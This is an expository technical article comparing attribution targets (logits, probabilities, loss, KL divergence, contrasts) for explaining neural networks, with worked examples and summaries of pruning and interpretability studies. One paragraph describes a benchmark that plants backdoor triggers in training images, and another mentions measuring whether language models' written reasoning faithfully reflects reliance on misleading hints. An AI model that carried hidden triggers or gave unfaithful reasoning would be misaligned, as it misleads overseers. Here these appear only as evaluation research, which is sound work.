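In practice, logit maps of ordinary image classifiers often pick out sensible regions, and Srinivas and Fleuret tried to find out why. Training fixes only the differences between logits, so the part they share can carry other information. They suggest that each logit partly reflects how typical the image is of its class, whether or not that helps to tell the classes apart. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An extra training term pulled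 one version's logit gradients towards the statistics of the images, and a different term pushed another version's away. They then replaced the pixels with the lowest relevance in each map with the image's average colour and measured accuracy. The first version's maps were better at identifying pixels the network could do without.

Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps from all the versions to explain the same standard network, and the first version's maps did this better than the standard network's own. A network's logit gradients are a poor record of how it decides if another network's gradients are a better guide to which pixels it needs. The two researchers advise against using logit gradients for explanation and recommend scoring pixel-removal tests by probability or accuracy instead of logits.

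Loss gradients can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret's second construction adds a small, rapid oscillation, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. The loss changes by at most ε, but its slope in each input can change by up to m · ε, and the changes over D inputs can total as much as m · ε · D. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while each slope can change by as much as 10, far more than any gradient in the example above. Two networks with nearly the same predictions can therefore have very different loss gradients.

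Actual removal would expose the ripple, because the ripple moves the target by at most 0.001 both before and after the removal and so changes the removal effect by at most 0.002. But removal would not expose the corner trick, because the altered network's logits do depend on the corner.

### Competition between answers

The main argument for differentiating the probability is that it takes the rival answers into account. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the slope of ln p_c can be rewritten as a sum over the rivals:

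s_c − s̄ = sum over k ≠ c of p_k(s_c − s_k).

For component B this is 0.245 × 2 + 0.090 × 1 = 0.58, as in the table. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore a sum of logit-difference gradients, one for each rival, weighted by how likely the network thinks that rival is. A logit difference puts all the weight on one rival of the user's choosing. (How to choose it is a question for work on a specific behaviour.)

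Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the same result for whole Grad-CAM maps. Let E_c be the map for class c based on its logit, before the final step that sets negative values to zero. The map based on the probability of c is then

p_c × the sum over k ≠ c of p_k(E_c − E_k).

The proof works because Grad-CAM only averages gradients and multiplies them by activations, and both operations preserve weighted sums. Cai illustrates the theorem with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer, but the probability map subtracts the logit map for "boxer", which removes the highlighting on the dog.

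The problem also affects methods that don't use plain gradients. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score back through the network by its own rules. For a picture with a zebra and an elephant, the technique produced the same map for both classes, showing both animals. A version that contrasted each class with the others showed only the zebra for "zebra".

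Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, measured the difference by repeating experiments from Wang and Wang (2022). In one test, on nine networks, they changed the pixels of ImageNet pictures by up to 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction each gradient indicated. Following the gradient of the class's logit raised the logit, but not accuracy or the probability of the class. Following the gradient of the probability, or of the logit difference with the strongest rival, raised both accuracy and the probability. Moving along a quantity's gradient is expected to raise that quantity, but the test also shows that the logit can rise in real classifiers without making the answer more likely.

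Their second test used a VGG-16 network trained to tell 200 species of bird apart. They selected pictures where the second most likely species had a probability above 10%, made Grad-CAM maps for the top two species, and kept only the regions with positive scores or only those with negative scores, blurring the rest. Logit maps and probability maps altered equal numbers of pixels. They then measured the share of probability that went to the species in question, counting only the top two:

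| Species and region kept | Full picture | Logit map | Probability map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top species, positive region | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top species, negative region | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up, positive region | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Runner-up, negative region | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

In the last row, the most informative one, keeping only the evidence against the runner-up should lower the runner-up's share. The share fell from 0.288 to 0.199 with the probability map but rose to 0.402 with the logit map. Blurring may account for some of the rise by pulling both species towards an even split. Filling the removed regions with zeros or average colours instead of blurring them gave a similar pattern.

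In these pictures, two species were in close competition, and the test measured the balance between them. A contrast ought to help most in that setting. The result is good evidence for using the probability, or a logit difference, to explain why a network chose one answer over another, but it is weaker evidence about pictures with only one plausible answer.

### Confident predictions

The usual argument for logits is that the gradient of the probability vanishes when the network is sure of its answer. The weighted sum over rivals shows how this happens. Dividing each rival's probability by 1 − p_c gives weights α_k that add up to 1, and the slope of the probability becomes

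p_c(1 − p_c) × (s_c − the sum over k ≠ c of α_k s_k).

The term in brackets compares the answer's logit with an average over its rivals, and it need not be small. For the probability, the factor in front of the brackets is 0.25 when p_c is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p_c is 0.999. For the log-probability and the loss, the factor is 1 − p_c, which also approaches zero as p_c approaches 1.

For any one example, this factor is the same for all components, so it doesn't affect the ranking in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change the result. Cai describes a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that an 18-layer network classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The map based on the logit highlighted the animal, but the map based on probability did not. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so a probability that close to 1 rounds to exactly 1, and the weight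 on the axolotl logit becomes zero.

One remedy is to drop the factor, which vanishes for confident examples, and compute the bracket directly. The weights α_k depend only on the logits of the rival classes, so nothing has to be subtracted from a number close to 1. This is the weighted contrast that Wang and Wang proposed and Eriksson and colleagues tested, and it keeps the comparison with the rivals. The factor also matters when a user averages over many examples, because it makes confident ones contribute almost nothing.

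Cai's remedy is to differentiate the sum of the logit and the log-probability. When the network is very confident, the second term vanishes and leaves the logit map. However, the weights add up to 1 again, so a shift shared by all the logits changes the target. In the worked example, the scores would be 2 for A, 1.58 for B, 0.73 for C and 0.36 for D, which ranks A first again even though it has no effect on any probability.

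Cai compared the three targets on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using the class the network predicted. One test multiplied each picture by its map, so that mainly the highlighted region remained, and another masked that region:

| Target | Average fall in probability with the highlighted region kept | Pictures where keeping it raised the probability | Average fall with the highlighted region masked |
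|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30% | 24% | 42% |
| Probability | 33% | 21% | 39% |
| Logit plus log-probability | 19% | 34% | 52% |

A good map should have a low first number and high second and third numbers. The logit did slightly better than the probability on all three measures, even though all three measure changes in probability. This need not contradict the bird experiment, because Cai used every picture, including those on which the network was nearly certain, whereas Eriksson and colleagues kept only those in which another class was a serious rival.

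The comparison is weak evidence for adding the two targets together. The combined target scored much better than either alone, but its maps were also 34% to 40% larger in total intensity. A larger map leaves more of the picture in place in the first test and hides more of it in the second, which would improve all three numbers even if the map were no better at highlighting the right regions. Cai warns that a map covering nearly the whole picture can get almost perfect scores on some such measures.

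### Tests with planted evidence

Lerma and Lucas describe the debate as a disagreement over whether a classifier's output is its logits, with probabilities as a convenient way to display them, or its probabilities, with logits as an intermediate step. They favour the second view because the training loss compares probabilities with the correct answer. Even the standard software function that takes logits as input applies softmax internally before computing the loss.

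They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients. They say Grad-CAM may do better with logits, while methods that collect gradients along a path may do better with probabilities. The best-known path method is *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient at points between a baseline and the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. Some of those points should lie where the probability is still changing, so the average is less likely to vanish.

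Researchers can check this advice by planting the evidence themselves. Bastings and colleagues inserted tokens that determined the label, then ran each gradient method with both logits and probabilities. Choosing between them did not change how often the planted tokens ranked at the top for gradient size or gradient times embedding. For the mean of the gradient in BERT, it changed the result by at most 0.04.

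Bastings and colleagues' classifiers had two possible labels and turned each logit into a probability separately, using the S-shaped function from the first section. The slope of the probability is then p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, so the two rankings have to agree, apart from rounding. Their result can sometimes reassure people using classifiers of this design, but it doesn't show that logits and probabilities are interchangeable when softmax computes each answer's probability from all the logits.

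The choice did matter for integrated gradients. These are the average shares of planted tokens found in the top places, over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with 100 steps along the path:

| Model and baseline | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, zeros | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, embedding of the "unknown word" token | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| BERT, zeros | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| BERT, embedding of the "mask" token | 0.65 | 0.43 |

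Logits did at least as well in every row, and they did better in all nine combinations with the mask baseline in BERT. Lerma and Lucas expected the opposite for path methods.

A likely reason is that the factor p(1 − p) changes along the path. It is largest where the probability p is near a half and close to zero where p is near 0 or 1, so an average of probability gradients depends mostly on the few steps with intermediate probabilities. The inputs at those steps are mixtures of real text and baseline, which were not in the training data. An average of logit gradients weights every step equally.

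The same reasoning explains a small test by Lerma and Lucas, who replaced the probability with its logarithm. Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, since Grad-CAM uses the gradient at one point, where the gradients of the two targets differ only by a constant factor. The maps from a path-based version of Grad-CAM did change, because the factor varies along the path.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, added a watermark or an invisible pattern to some training images and gave those images a false label. The trained network then chose that label for up to 100% of images containing the pattern. They used nine attribution methods to explain the false label and replaced the highest-scoring pixels with those of the clean image. A good method should find the pattern, so replacing those pixels should stop the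 network from choosing the false label. To compare targets, they replaced as many pixels as the pattern occupied and recorded how often the network still chose the false label and how much of the pattern the method had found.

The results on three image datasets again went against Lerma and Lucas's advice. Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities, and the four path methods did better with logits. For plain gradient methods, neither choice was consistently better on whether the false answer survived, but logits helped them locate the planted pattern. Grad-CAM's better results with probabilities fit the experiment with birds, since a doctored picture contains evidence for both the original object and the planted pattern.

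The gap between the two targets narrowed as the number of classes grew, from 10 in CIFAR-10 to 1,000 in ImageNet. Yang and colleagues think this happens because softmax spreads probability over more answers. They may be right, but the datasets also differ in image size and subject, and a fair test would vary the number of classes while using the same images.

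## When the loss is close to its minimum

Most rankings are based on scores averaged over many examples. The slope of the cross-entropy loss includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, so each example gets a different weight in the average. The factor is 0.5 for an example where p is 50%, 0.1 where p is 90%, and 0.001 where p is 99.9%. If a component has the same effect on the logits in all three examples, the first contributes 500 times as much to its average score as the last.

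A well-trained network predicts most of its training examples correctly and with high confidence, so the average gradient mainly reflects the few it still predicts poorly. This average is useful for deciding what to train next, and it is accurate for small changes, since changing a component slightly has little effect on the loss for examples the network already predicts well. But removing a component can reduce the network's predictions on some of those examples to chance.

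### A rule and its exception

Mozer and Smolensky ran into this problem with a different loss. They trained a network with four on-off inputs, A to D, whose output should be on when A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. With two hidden units, training arrived at a solution in which one unit detected A and B together (the rule) and the other detected the case with everything off (the exception). The rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, so it should rank far above the other. These are the average relevance scores over 100 training runs:

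| Error function used for the score | Rule unit | Exception unit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, the size of target minus output | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| Squared error | 0.029 | 0.033 |

With squared error, the exception unit scores slightly higher than the rule unit. The slope of (t − o)² with respect to the output o is −2(t − o), which shrinks as the output approaches the target t. The network always learned the exception last, so the other 15 cases had much smaller errors and slopes. The rule unit's score averages about 0.002 per case over its 15 cases, compared with 0.033 for the exception unit. Absolute error has a slope of 1 or −1 however small the error is, and it gives per-case scores of 0.10 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

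In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, Segee and Carter applied the absolute-error score to small networks they trained to compute a sine wave. The score correlated well with the units' true relevance, but the size of a unit's weights predicted its relevance about as well, without an extra pass through the network.

### The same reversal with cross-entropy

A modern version of the test needs only two answers. The wrong answer's logit is fixed at zero and the correct answer's logit is z, so the correct answer has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). One component supplies all of z on 15 examples, each with p = 0.999 and z = 6.91. Another supplies all of z on a single example with p = 0.9 and z = 2.20. Removing either component sets z to zero and p to 0.5 on its examples, which raises the loss on each to 0.693.

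Gradient times activation on the loss is −(1 − p)z for each example. Leaving out the minus sign, the totals are:

| | Rule component | Exception component |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 15 × 0.001 × 6.91 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 2.20 = 0.22 |
| Actual rise in loss on removal | 15 × 0.692 = 10.4 | 0.59 |

The gradient puts the exception first by a factor of two, while removal puts the rule first by a factor of almost 18.

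Switching to absolute error would not help here, because the output is a probability produced by an S-curve whose slope, p(1 − p), also shrinks as p approaches 1. The absolute-error scores would be 0.10 and 0.20. Mozer and Smolensky's units passed their totals through a similar curve, so absolute error probably reduced the weighting in their network without removing it. That was enough because the exception's error was not too different from the others.

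Differentiating the logit solves the problem in this example, because its gradient has no factor of 1 − p. The scores are then 15 × 6.91 = 104 for the rule and 2.2 for the exception, and removing either one changes the summed logits by exactly its score. Integrated gradients are another remedy.

### Where the rest of the loss goes

The missing part of the removal effect has an exact formula. It uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities q lies from another set p:

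KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

It is zero when the two sets are equal and positive otherwise.

Let p be the network's probabilities before a removal and q its probabilities afterwards. Let hᵢ be the change in logit i, and let S and S′ be the sums of exponentials in softmax before and after. The loss for correct answer c is ln S − z_c, so it changes by

(ln S′ − ln S) − h_c.

Since ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln S, the ratio inside the divergence is ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = (ln S′ − ln S) − hᵢ. Averaging this with weights pᵢ gives

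KL(p‖q) = (ln S′ − ln S) − (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …).

Substituting for ln S′ − ln S in the loss change gives

change in loss = (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … − h_c) + KL(p‖q).

*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity as part of a theory of how merging groups of similar weights affects a language model's loss. The term in brackets is the change in loss that the gradient predicts from the changes in the logits. The divergence is the rest of the change, and because it is never negative, the prediction is never too high. Only the term in brackets depends on which answer is correct.

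In the example with 15 cases against one, the split is:

| | Rule component | Exception component |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| KL divergence | 10.28 | 0.37 |
| Rise in loss | 10.38 | 0.59 |

The gradient captures 37% of the exception component's effect but only 1% of the rule component's. In a deep network, the layers before the logits add another error, which Cui and colleagues keep as a separate term that can be positive or negative.

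### Averages that cancel to zero

Training stops improving the loss at a *stationary point*, where the slope of the average training loss is zero for every weight. There, the signed average of gradient times activation is zero for every unit whose outgoing weights were all trainable, however important the unit is.

To see why, take a unit with activation a that feeds later units through weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Later unit j receives wⱼa plus signals from elsewhere. Let dⱼ be the slope of the loss with respect to that total on one example. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the weight wⱼ is dⱼa, and the slope with respect to the activation is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …. Multiplying the second of these by a gives

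a · ∂L/∂a = w₁(d₁a) + w₂(d₂a) + …,

which is the sum of each outgoing weight times its own gradient. The weights are the same on every example, so averaging over the training set replaces each dⱼa with the slope of the average loss with respect to wⱼ. At a stationary point all of those slopes are zero, and so is the sum.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on ten training examples that the network cannot tell apart. Nine have the answer "yes" and one has the answer "no". The loss is lowest when the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, so the unit's outgoing weight settles at 2.20. Gradient times activation is −0.22 on each of the nine examples and +1.98 on the tenth, and these values sum to zero. But removing the unit raises the total loss from 3.25 to 6.93. The linear term of the identity is zero, so the whole increase of 3.68 is KL divergence.

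Many networks train with *weight decay*, a penalty of ½ω times the sum of the squared weights, where ω sets its strength. Training balances the slope of the loss against the slope of the penalty, so the loss slope for each weight is −ωwⱼ instead of zero. The average of gradient times activation becomes −ω(w₁² + w₂² + …). With ω = 0.01 and outgoing weights of 3 and 4, the estimated rise in loss from removing the unit is 0.25. The gradient score therefore ranks units by the size of their outgoing weights, which can be calculated without running the network. Cui and colleagues derive the corresponding result for deleting a whole block of weights.

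The cancellation applies to the training loss averaged over the training data. The average over a narrower set of prompts is usually not zero, but if a component seems to lower the loss on one part of the training data, it must seem to raise the loss by the same total amount on the rest. A signed average over selected prompts therefore shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing the component's output would lower the loss on those prompts. This can be quite different from whether the model depends on the component for those prompts.

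Training may also end before a real network reaches a stationary point. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are rare in trained image networks, and that keeping the first-order term sometimes improves pruning considerably. So the signed average can still carry some information, but it is only what remains after large positive and negative terms cancel, and it shrinks as the network is trained better.

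### Second derivatives and absolute values

If the slope is zero, it is natural to use the curvature instead. LeCun, Denker and Solla did this in 1990 with a pruning method called Optimal Brain Damage. As *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains, they assumed that training had reached a minimum and dropped the first-order term. They also ignored interactions between weights, so they estimated that deleting weight w would increase the loss by ½Hw², where H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w.

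Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole table of second derivatives, the *Hessian*, and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. The estimated cost of deleting weight q is

w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the entry for that weight on the diagonal of the inverse Hessian.

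The two methods can disagree when weights have overlapping effects on the loss. Suppose a network has three weights, all equal to 1. The loss has a second derivative of 2 with respect to each of the first two weights, and their mixed second derivative is 1.8. The third weight has a second derivative of 1 and doesn't interact with the others. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting each weight would raise the loss by 1, 1 and 0.5 respectively, so it deletes the third. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates increases of 0.19, 0.19 and 0.5, so it deletes one of the first two and raises the other to 1.9, which offsets most of the deletion's effect on the loss.

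Hassibi and Stork found that weights interacted strongly in every problem they tried. On a nine-weight network that computed XOR, only their method deleted the right weight from every starting point. On three standard logic problems, it produced networks with 14, 15 and 4 weights that matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39.

For attribution, though, the increase in loss after adjusting the other weights is a different measure from the removal effect. If two weights overlap, either would look unimportant under Optimal Brain Surgeon, even if deleting it without adjusting the rest would greatly increase the loss. Optimal Brain Damage comes closer to measuring the removal effect of a single weight.

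*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that later work extended the second-order approach to networks whose gradient is not zero, by keeping both the first-order and second-order terms. Even with both terms, the estimate can be far too low when the network is very confident. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss in a two-answer logit z is p(1 − p), so the second-order term adds ½p(1 − p)z² to the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the whole logit. For the ten indistinguishable examples, the combined estimate is 2.17, compared with zero from the gradient alone and a true figure of 3.68. For the 15 examples against one, the combined estimate for the rule component is 0.46, slightly above the other component's 0.44, but its true effect is 10.4. At a probability of 0.999, the gradient and curvature of the loss are both nearly zero.

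Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, kept the first derivative but took the absolute value of gradient times activation for each example before averaging. They argue that after enough training the signed scores average to zero but still vary between examples. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute score is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

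This probably explains why Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial when they pruned attention heads. Using the absolute value also takes little computation. In Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to score the network, although they say a better implementation could reduce the extra time to 50%.

For the ten indistinguishable examples, the absolute scores add up to 3.95 instead of zero, so the unit no longer looks useless. But this total reflects the spread of the scores, not the effect of removing the unit, so a unit with strong but opposite effects on different examples will score highly whether or not the network depends on it. Taking absolute values also doesn't correct for confidence. In the example of 15 against one, each component's scores all have the same sign, so the totals remain 0.10 and 0.22.

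### KL divergence as the target

KL divergence has a gradient of exactly zero at the unmodified network, although it otherwise seems a sensible target for attribution. It makes up much of the removal effect, covers all the answers at once and needs no labels. Researchers looking for the parts of a language model behind a behaviour have often used it to measure the effect of actually removing parts.

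The KL divergence between the unmodified run and itself is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero. If p is the unmodified run's distribution, held fixed, and q is the modified run's, the slope of KL(p‖q) with respect to logit i is qᵢ − pᵢ, which is zero for every logit when q = p. For this reason, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses targets specific to each task, such as the logit difference. Taking the gradient on a corrupted prompt, as Nanda's version of attribution patching does, also avoids the zero gradient, because q and p then differ.

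The first term that survives at the unmodified run is of second order. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives it as half the variance of the logit changes, with each answer weighted by its probability. The same quantity can be written over pairs of answers:

KL ≈ ½ × the sum over pairs of pᵢpⱼ(hᵢ − hⱼ)².

The divergence measures how much a change shifts the balance between plausible answers. In Xu's example, a model splits its probability evenly between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a divergence of about ½ε². Making the same change to the logits of two very unlikely words gives a divergence near zero.

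The four components from the previous section show what this measures. The answers had probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and each component fed the three logits directly:

| Component | Contribution to the logits | Gradient of KL | Second-order estimate | Actual KL on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| C | (0, −3, 0) | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
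| D | (0, 0, −4) | 0 | 0.66 | 1.40 |

The second-order term is correctly zero for A and recovers much of the effect of the other three. It underestimates D for the same reason the loss gradient did. The term also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a component supports the right answer or a wrong one.

We can estimate this term using only ordinary backward passes. For each estimate, we draw an answer at random from the network's own probabilities, compute the slope of its log-probability with respect to the component, and square that slope. The average of these squares over many draws is the variance of the logit slopes, called the *Fisher information*. Multiplying it by half the squared change in the component gives the second-order estimate. Hassibi and Stork mention that a version of their method based on cross-entropy or KL divergence uses the same quantity in place of the Hessian.

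Xu tested how far this differs from measuring how much the logits move. In ten language models, Xu changed the final internal state along the directions that affect the logits least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the predictions several times as much. The leading candidate words differ from each other along these directions more than words across the whole vocabulary do.

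### Near-certain outputs and overflow

Measuring the divergence after a real removal avoids the zero gradient, but the result can be unstable when the outputs are nearly certain. Suppose the network gives an answer a probability of 0.999. If a removal cuts that to one in a million, the divergence is 13.8. If it cuts it to one in a billion, the divergence is 20.7, although both probabilities are effectively zero for most purposes. An average of these divergences can therefore depend mostly on how small such probabilities become.

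Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) met a related problem in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, when they tested whether language models reach an answer through their written reasoning or directly from the prompt. One of their measures was the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with and without direct access to the prompt. In a model trained to repair faulty code, this divergence depended strongly on how uncertain the answer was, but not in a consistent direction. The share of the loss gradient on the prompt's tokens varied much more smoothly.

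This is less surprising than it looks, because a share divides one gradient by another. If the answer is a single token, the factor 1 − p appears in both gradients and cancels. The comparison supports dividing out the confidence factor within each example, but it gives no reason to trust raw loss gradients averaged over examples. Smooth results can also still be inaccurate. Jia and colleagues had some outside evidence of accuracy from two models that differed in how often their reasoning included an admission of following a misleading hint. The gradient shares ranked the two models as expected, while a KL measure of reliance on the reasoning ranked them in the opposite order.

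The KL divergence becomes infinite if softmax rounds a probability in its denominator to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this rounding was common in Pythia-160M, a small language model, even in double precision. They reported differences in logits or probabilities instead, and the KL experiments they completed led to similar conclusions. Software can usually avoid the infinity by calculating each log-probability directly from the logits as zᵢ − ln S, but very unlikely answers can still have a large effect on the result.

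### Scoring training examples

The same weighting appears when researchers score training examples instead of parts of a network. An *influence function* estimates how a target, such as the loss on a test question, would change if one example were left out of training. It combines the target's gradient with respect to the weights, the inverse of the Hessian, and the gradient of the example's loss. Error weighting can enter through both gradients, because the loss gradient is small for training examples the model already predicts well and for test questions it already answers well.

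Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, put this weighting to deliberate use. They wanted to know which training sentences teach a language model to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Accuracy has no useful gradient, because it jumps between right and wrong. They defined the margin m as the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of its ungrammatical twin, and used the *logistic margin loss*,

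−ln(1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)).

The slope of this loss is the slope of the margin, m, multiplied by −1/(1 + eᵐ). The size of this factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided, 0.018 when the margin is 4 in favour of the grammatical sentence, and 0.88 when it is 2 in favour of the ungrammatical one. The target therefore gives more weight to weak or mistaken preferences, where Dai and colleagues expected training data to matter most. They also divided each score by a measure of the training sentence's gradient size, so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate.

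To test the scores, they retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly contain the grammatical pattern being studied. These sentences made up about 2.5% of the training text. They ran this test for 15 patterns and five models. Accuracy always fell further than after removing a matched random set. The extra drop was 3 to 44 percentage points depending on the pattern, with a median of about 12.

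The scores therefore picked out sentences that mattered. Accuracy generally fell most on patterns the models had learned poorly, including one with only 55% accuracy before the removal. Dai and colleagues suggest that these patterns depend on a small set of sentences. Another likely reason is that a nearly even preference is easier to reverse. This cannot be the only reason if accuracy is a fair guide to how strong the preferences are, because accuracy on one pattern with 82% accuracy still fell by 42 points more than with random removal.

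When answers have more than one token, the loss can add up the token losses or average them, and this choice affects which examples look influential. If each token contributes a gradient of the same size in an unrelated direction, the gradient for a 100-token answer is typically 10 times as large as for a one-token answer when the loss adds, and a tenth as large when it averages. A score based on the product of two gradients would therefore favour long answers under adding and short ones under averaging, regardless of their content. LESS, a method for selecting training data, removes this effect of gradient size by comparing gradients by their cosine, which depends only on their directions.

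The direction of the loss gradient is also biased toward the format of the answer, as Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured text, and compared the loss gradients in eight language models. After correcting for noise, the cosine between gradients was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format and about zero for the same benchmark in different kinds of format.

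The weights in the loss gradient may partly explain why gradients align across subjects. On a four-option question, most of the remaining error is on the four option labels, whether the subject is science or history, so the gradient comes mainly from the same few logits. Shared labels can't be the whole explanation, because gradients for questions with options labelled A to D also aligned with those for questions with options labelled 1 to 4.

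Kim and colleagues found the same bias in the data LESS selected for three target benchmarks. In the data selected for a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. Worked answers were 2.4 times as common in the data for a benchmark that called for step-by-step reasoning, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the data for a short-answer benchmark. Examples in the right format often improve benchmark scores, so the selections may still be useful. But high gradient similarity is weak evidence that two examples require the same knowledge or skill unless the researcher has also compared examples with different formats.

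## Stating the behaviour as a contrast

Someone who asks why a language model gave an answer usually wants to know why it gave that answer instead of another. The attribution target should include the alternative answer, because the components that attribution identifies depend on it. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". The scores pointed to "dog" when they asked why the model chose "barking" over "crying", and to "stop" when the alternative was "walking".

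Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose three words in the prompt add these amounts to the logits of four possible next words:

| Word in the prompt | barking | crying | walking | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for "barking" then depend on what we subtract:

| Target | from | dog | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
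| Logit of "barking" | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "barking" minus "crying" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "barking" minus "walking" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "barking" minus "the" | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Contrasting the answer with an alternative cancels any effect that is equal on both. "From" makes a verb ending in "-ing" more likely, which is why it ranks first for the plain logit, but it favours "barking" and "crying" equally and so can't explain a choice between them. The model may still depend on "from", since without it the next word might not be a verb. The same is true of an attention head or a neuron that raises both answers equally. To find the components that make the model produce an "-ing" verb, the user needs an alternative that isn't one, such as "the".

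Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs, which trace a model's next word back through its learned features, compare that word with a much broader alternative. Their output target is the word's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. An amount added to every logit cancels, as in any contrast, but "from" would still score highly because most words in the vocabulary don't fit after it.

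### Tests of contrastive explanations

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing scores: the L1 norm of the gradient, gradient times embedding, and the measured effect of setting a word's embedding to zero. In each, they replaced the model's output for the answer with that output minus the output for the alternative.

Their first test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". In each pair, a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should settle the choice, here "Katherine". Across 12 sets of pairs and two models, the contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than the ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores were sometimes no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one. This makes sense if ordinary scores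 tend to be high for the word just before the prediction, as with "from" above.

The model may not rely on the word that determines the verb's form under a grammar rule. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, give the example "A report about the Impressionists has". Under the rule, the verb is singular because "report" is singular, but the model could reasonably infer this from "A". If it did, a score that accurately ranked "A" first would fail a test based on the rule.

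Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, with or without an explanation. They collected 4,000 guesses and arranged the examples so that the model was right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses:

| Explanation shown | All examples | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| Gradient times embedding | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
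| The same, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| Erasing words | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| The same, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 |

The contrast added about 1.5 percentage points. Yin and Neubig report this gain as statistically significant, but it is small. When the model was wrong, even the students with contrastive explanations did barely better than chance.

Their third experiment gives the best evidence that the choice of alternative matters. They took common words as answers, explained each one against 10,000 alternatives in 500 sentences, and grouped the alternatives whose explanations were similar. For "he", one group consisted of female words such as "she" and "herself". One group for "page" consisted of plural nouns, and one for "man" consisted mostly of inanimate things such as "ship" and "glass". Alternatives that posed the same linguistic choice thus had explanations that highlighted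 similar input words. The experiment scored only input words, so it doesn't show how much the ranking of a model's internal parts would change with a different alternative.

### Choosing the alternative

Sarti and colleagues take the alternative from the model's own output. They translate a sentence with and without the sentences before it, and look for words that the context changed. In one passage, a mob of market women forces a king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The next sentence refers to the royal pair as "they". The model translated this as the masculine "ils" without context and the feminine "elles" with it. French uses "ils" for a mixed group, so the context had introduced an error. Attribution traced "elles" to the market women, which suggests that the model had linked the pronoun to the wrong people.

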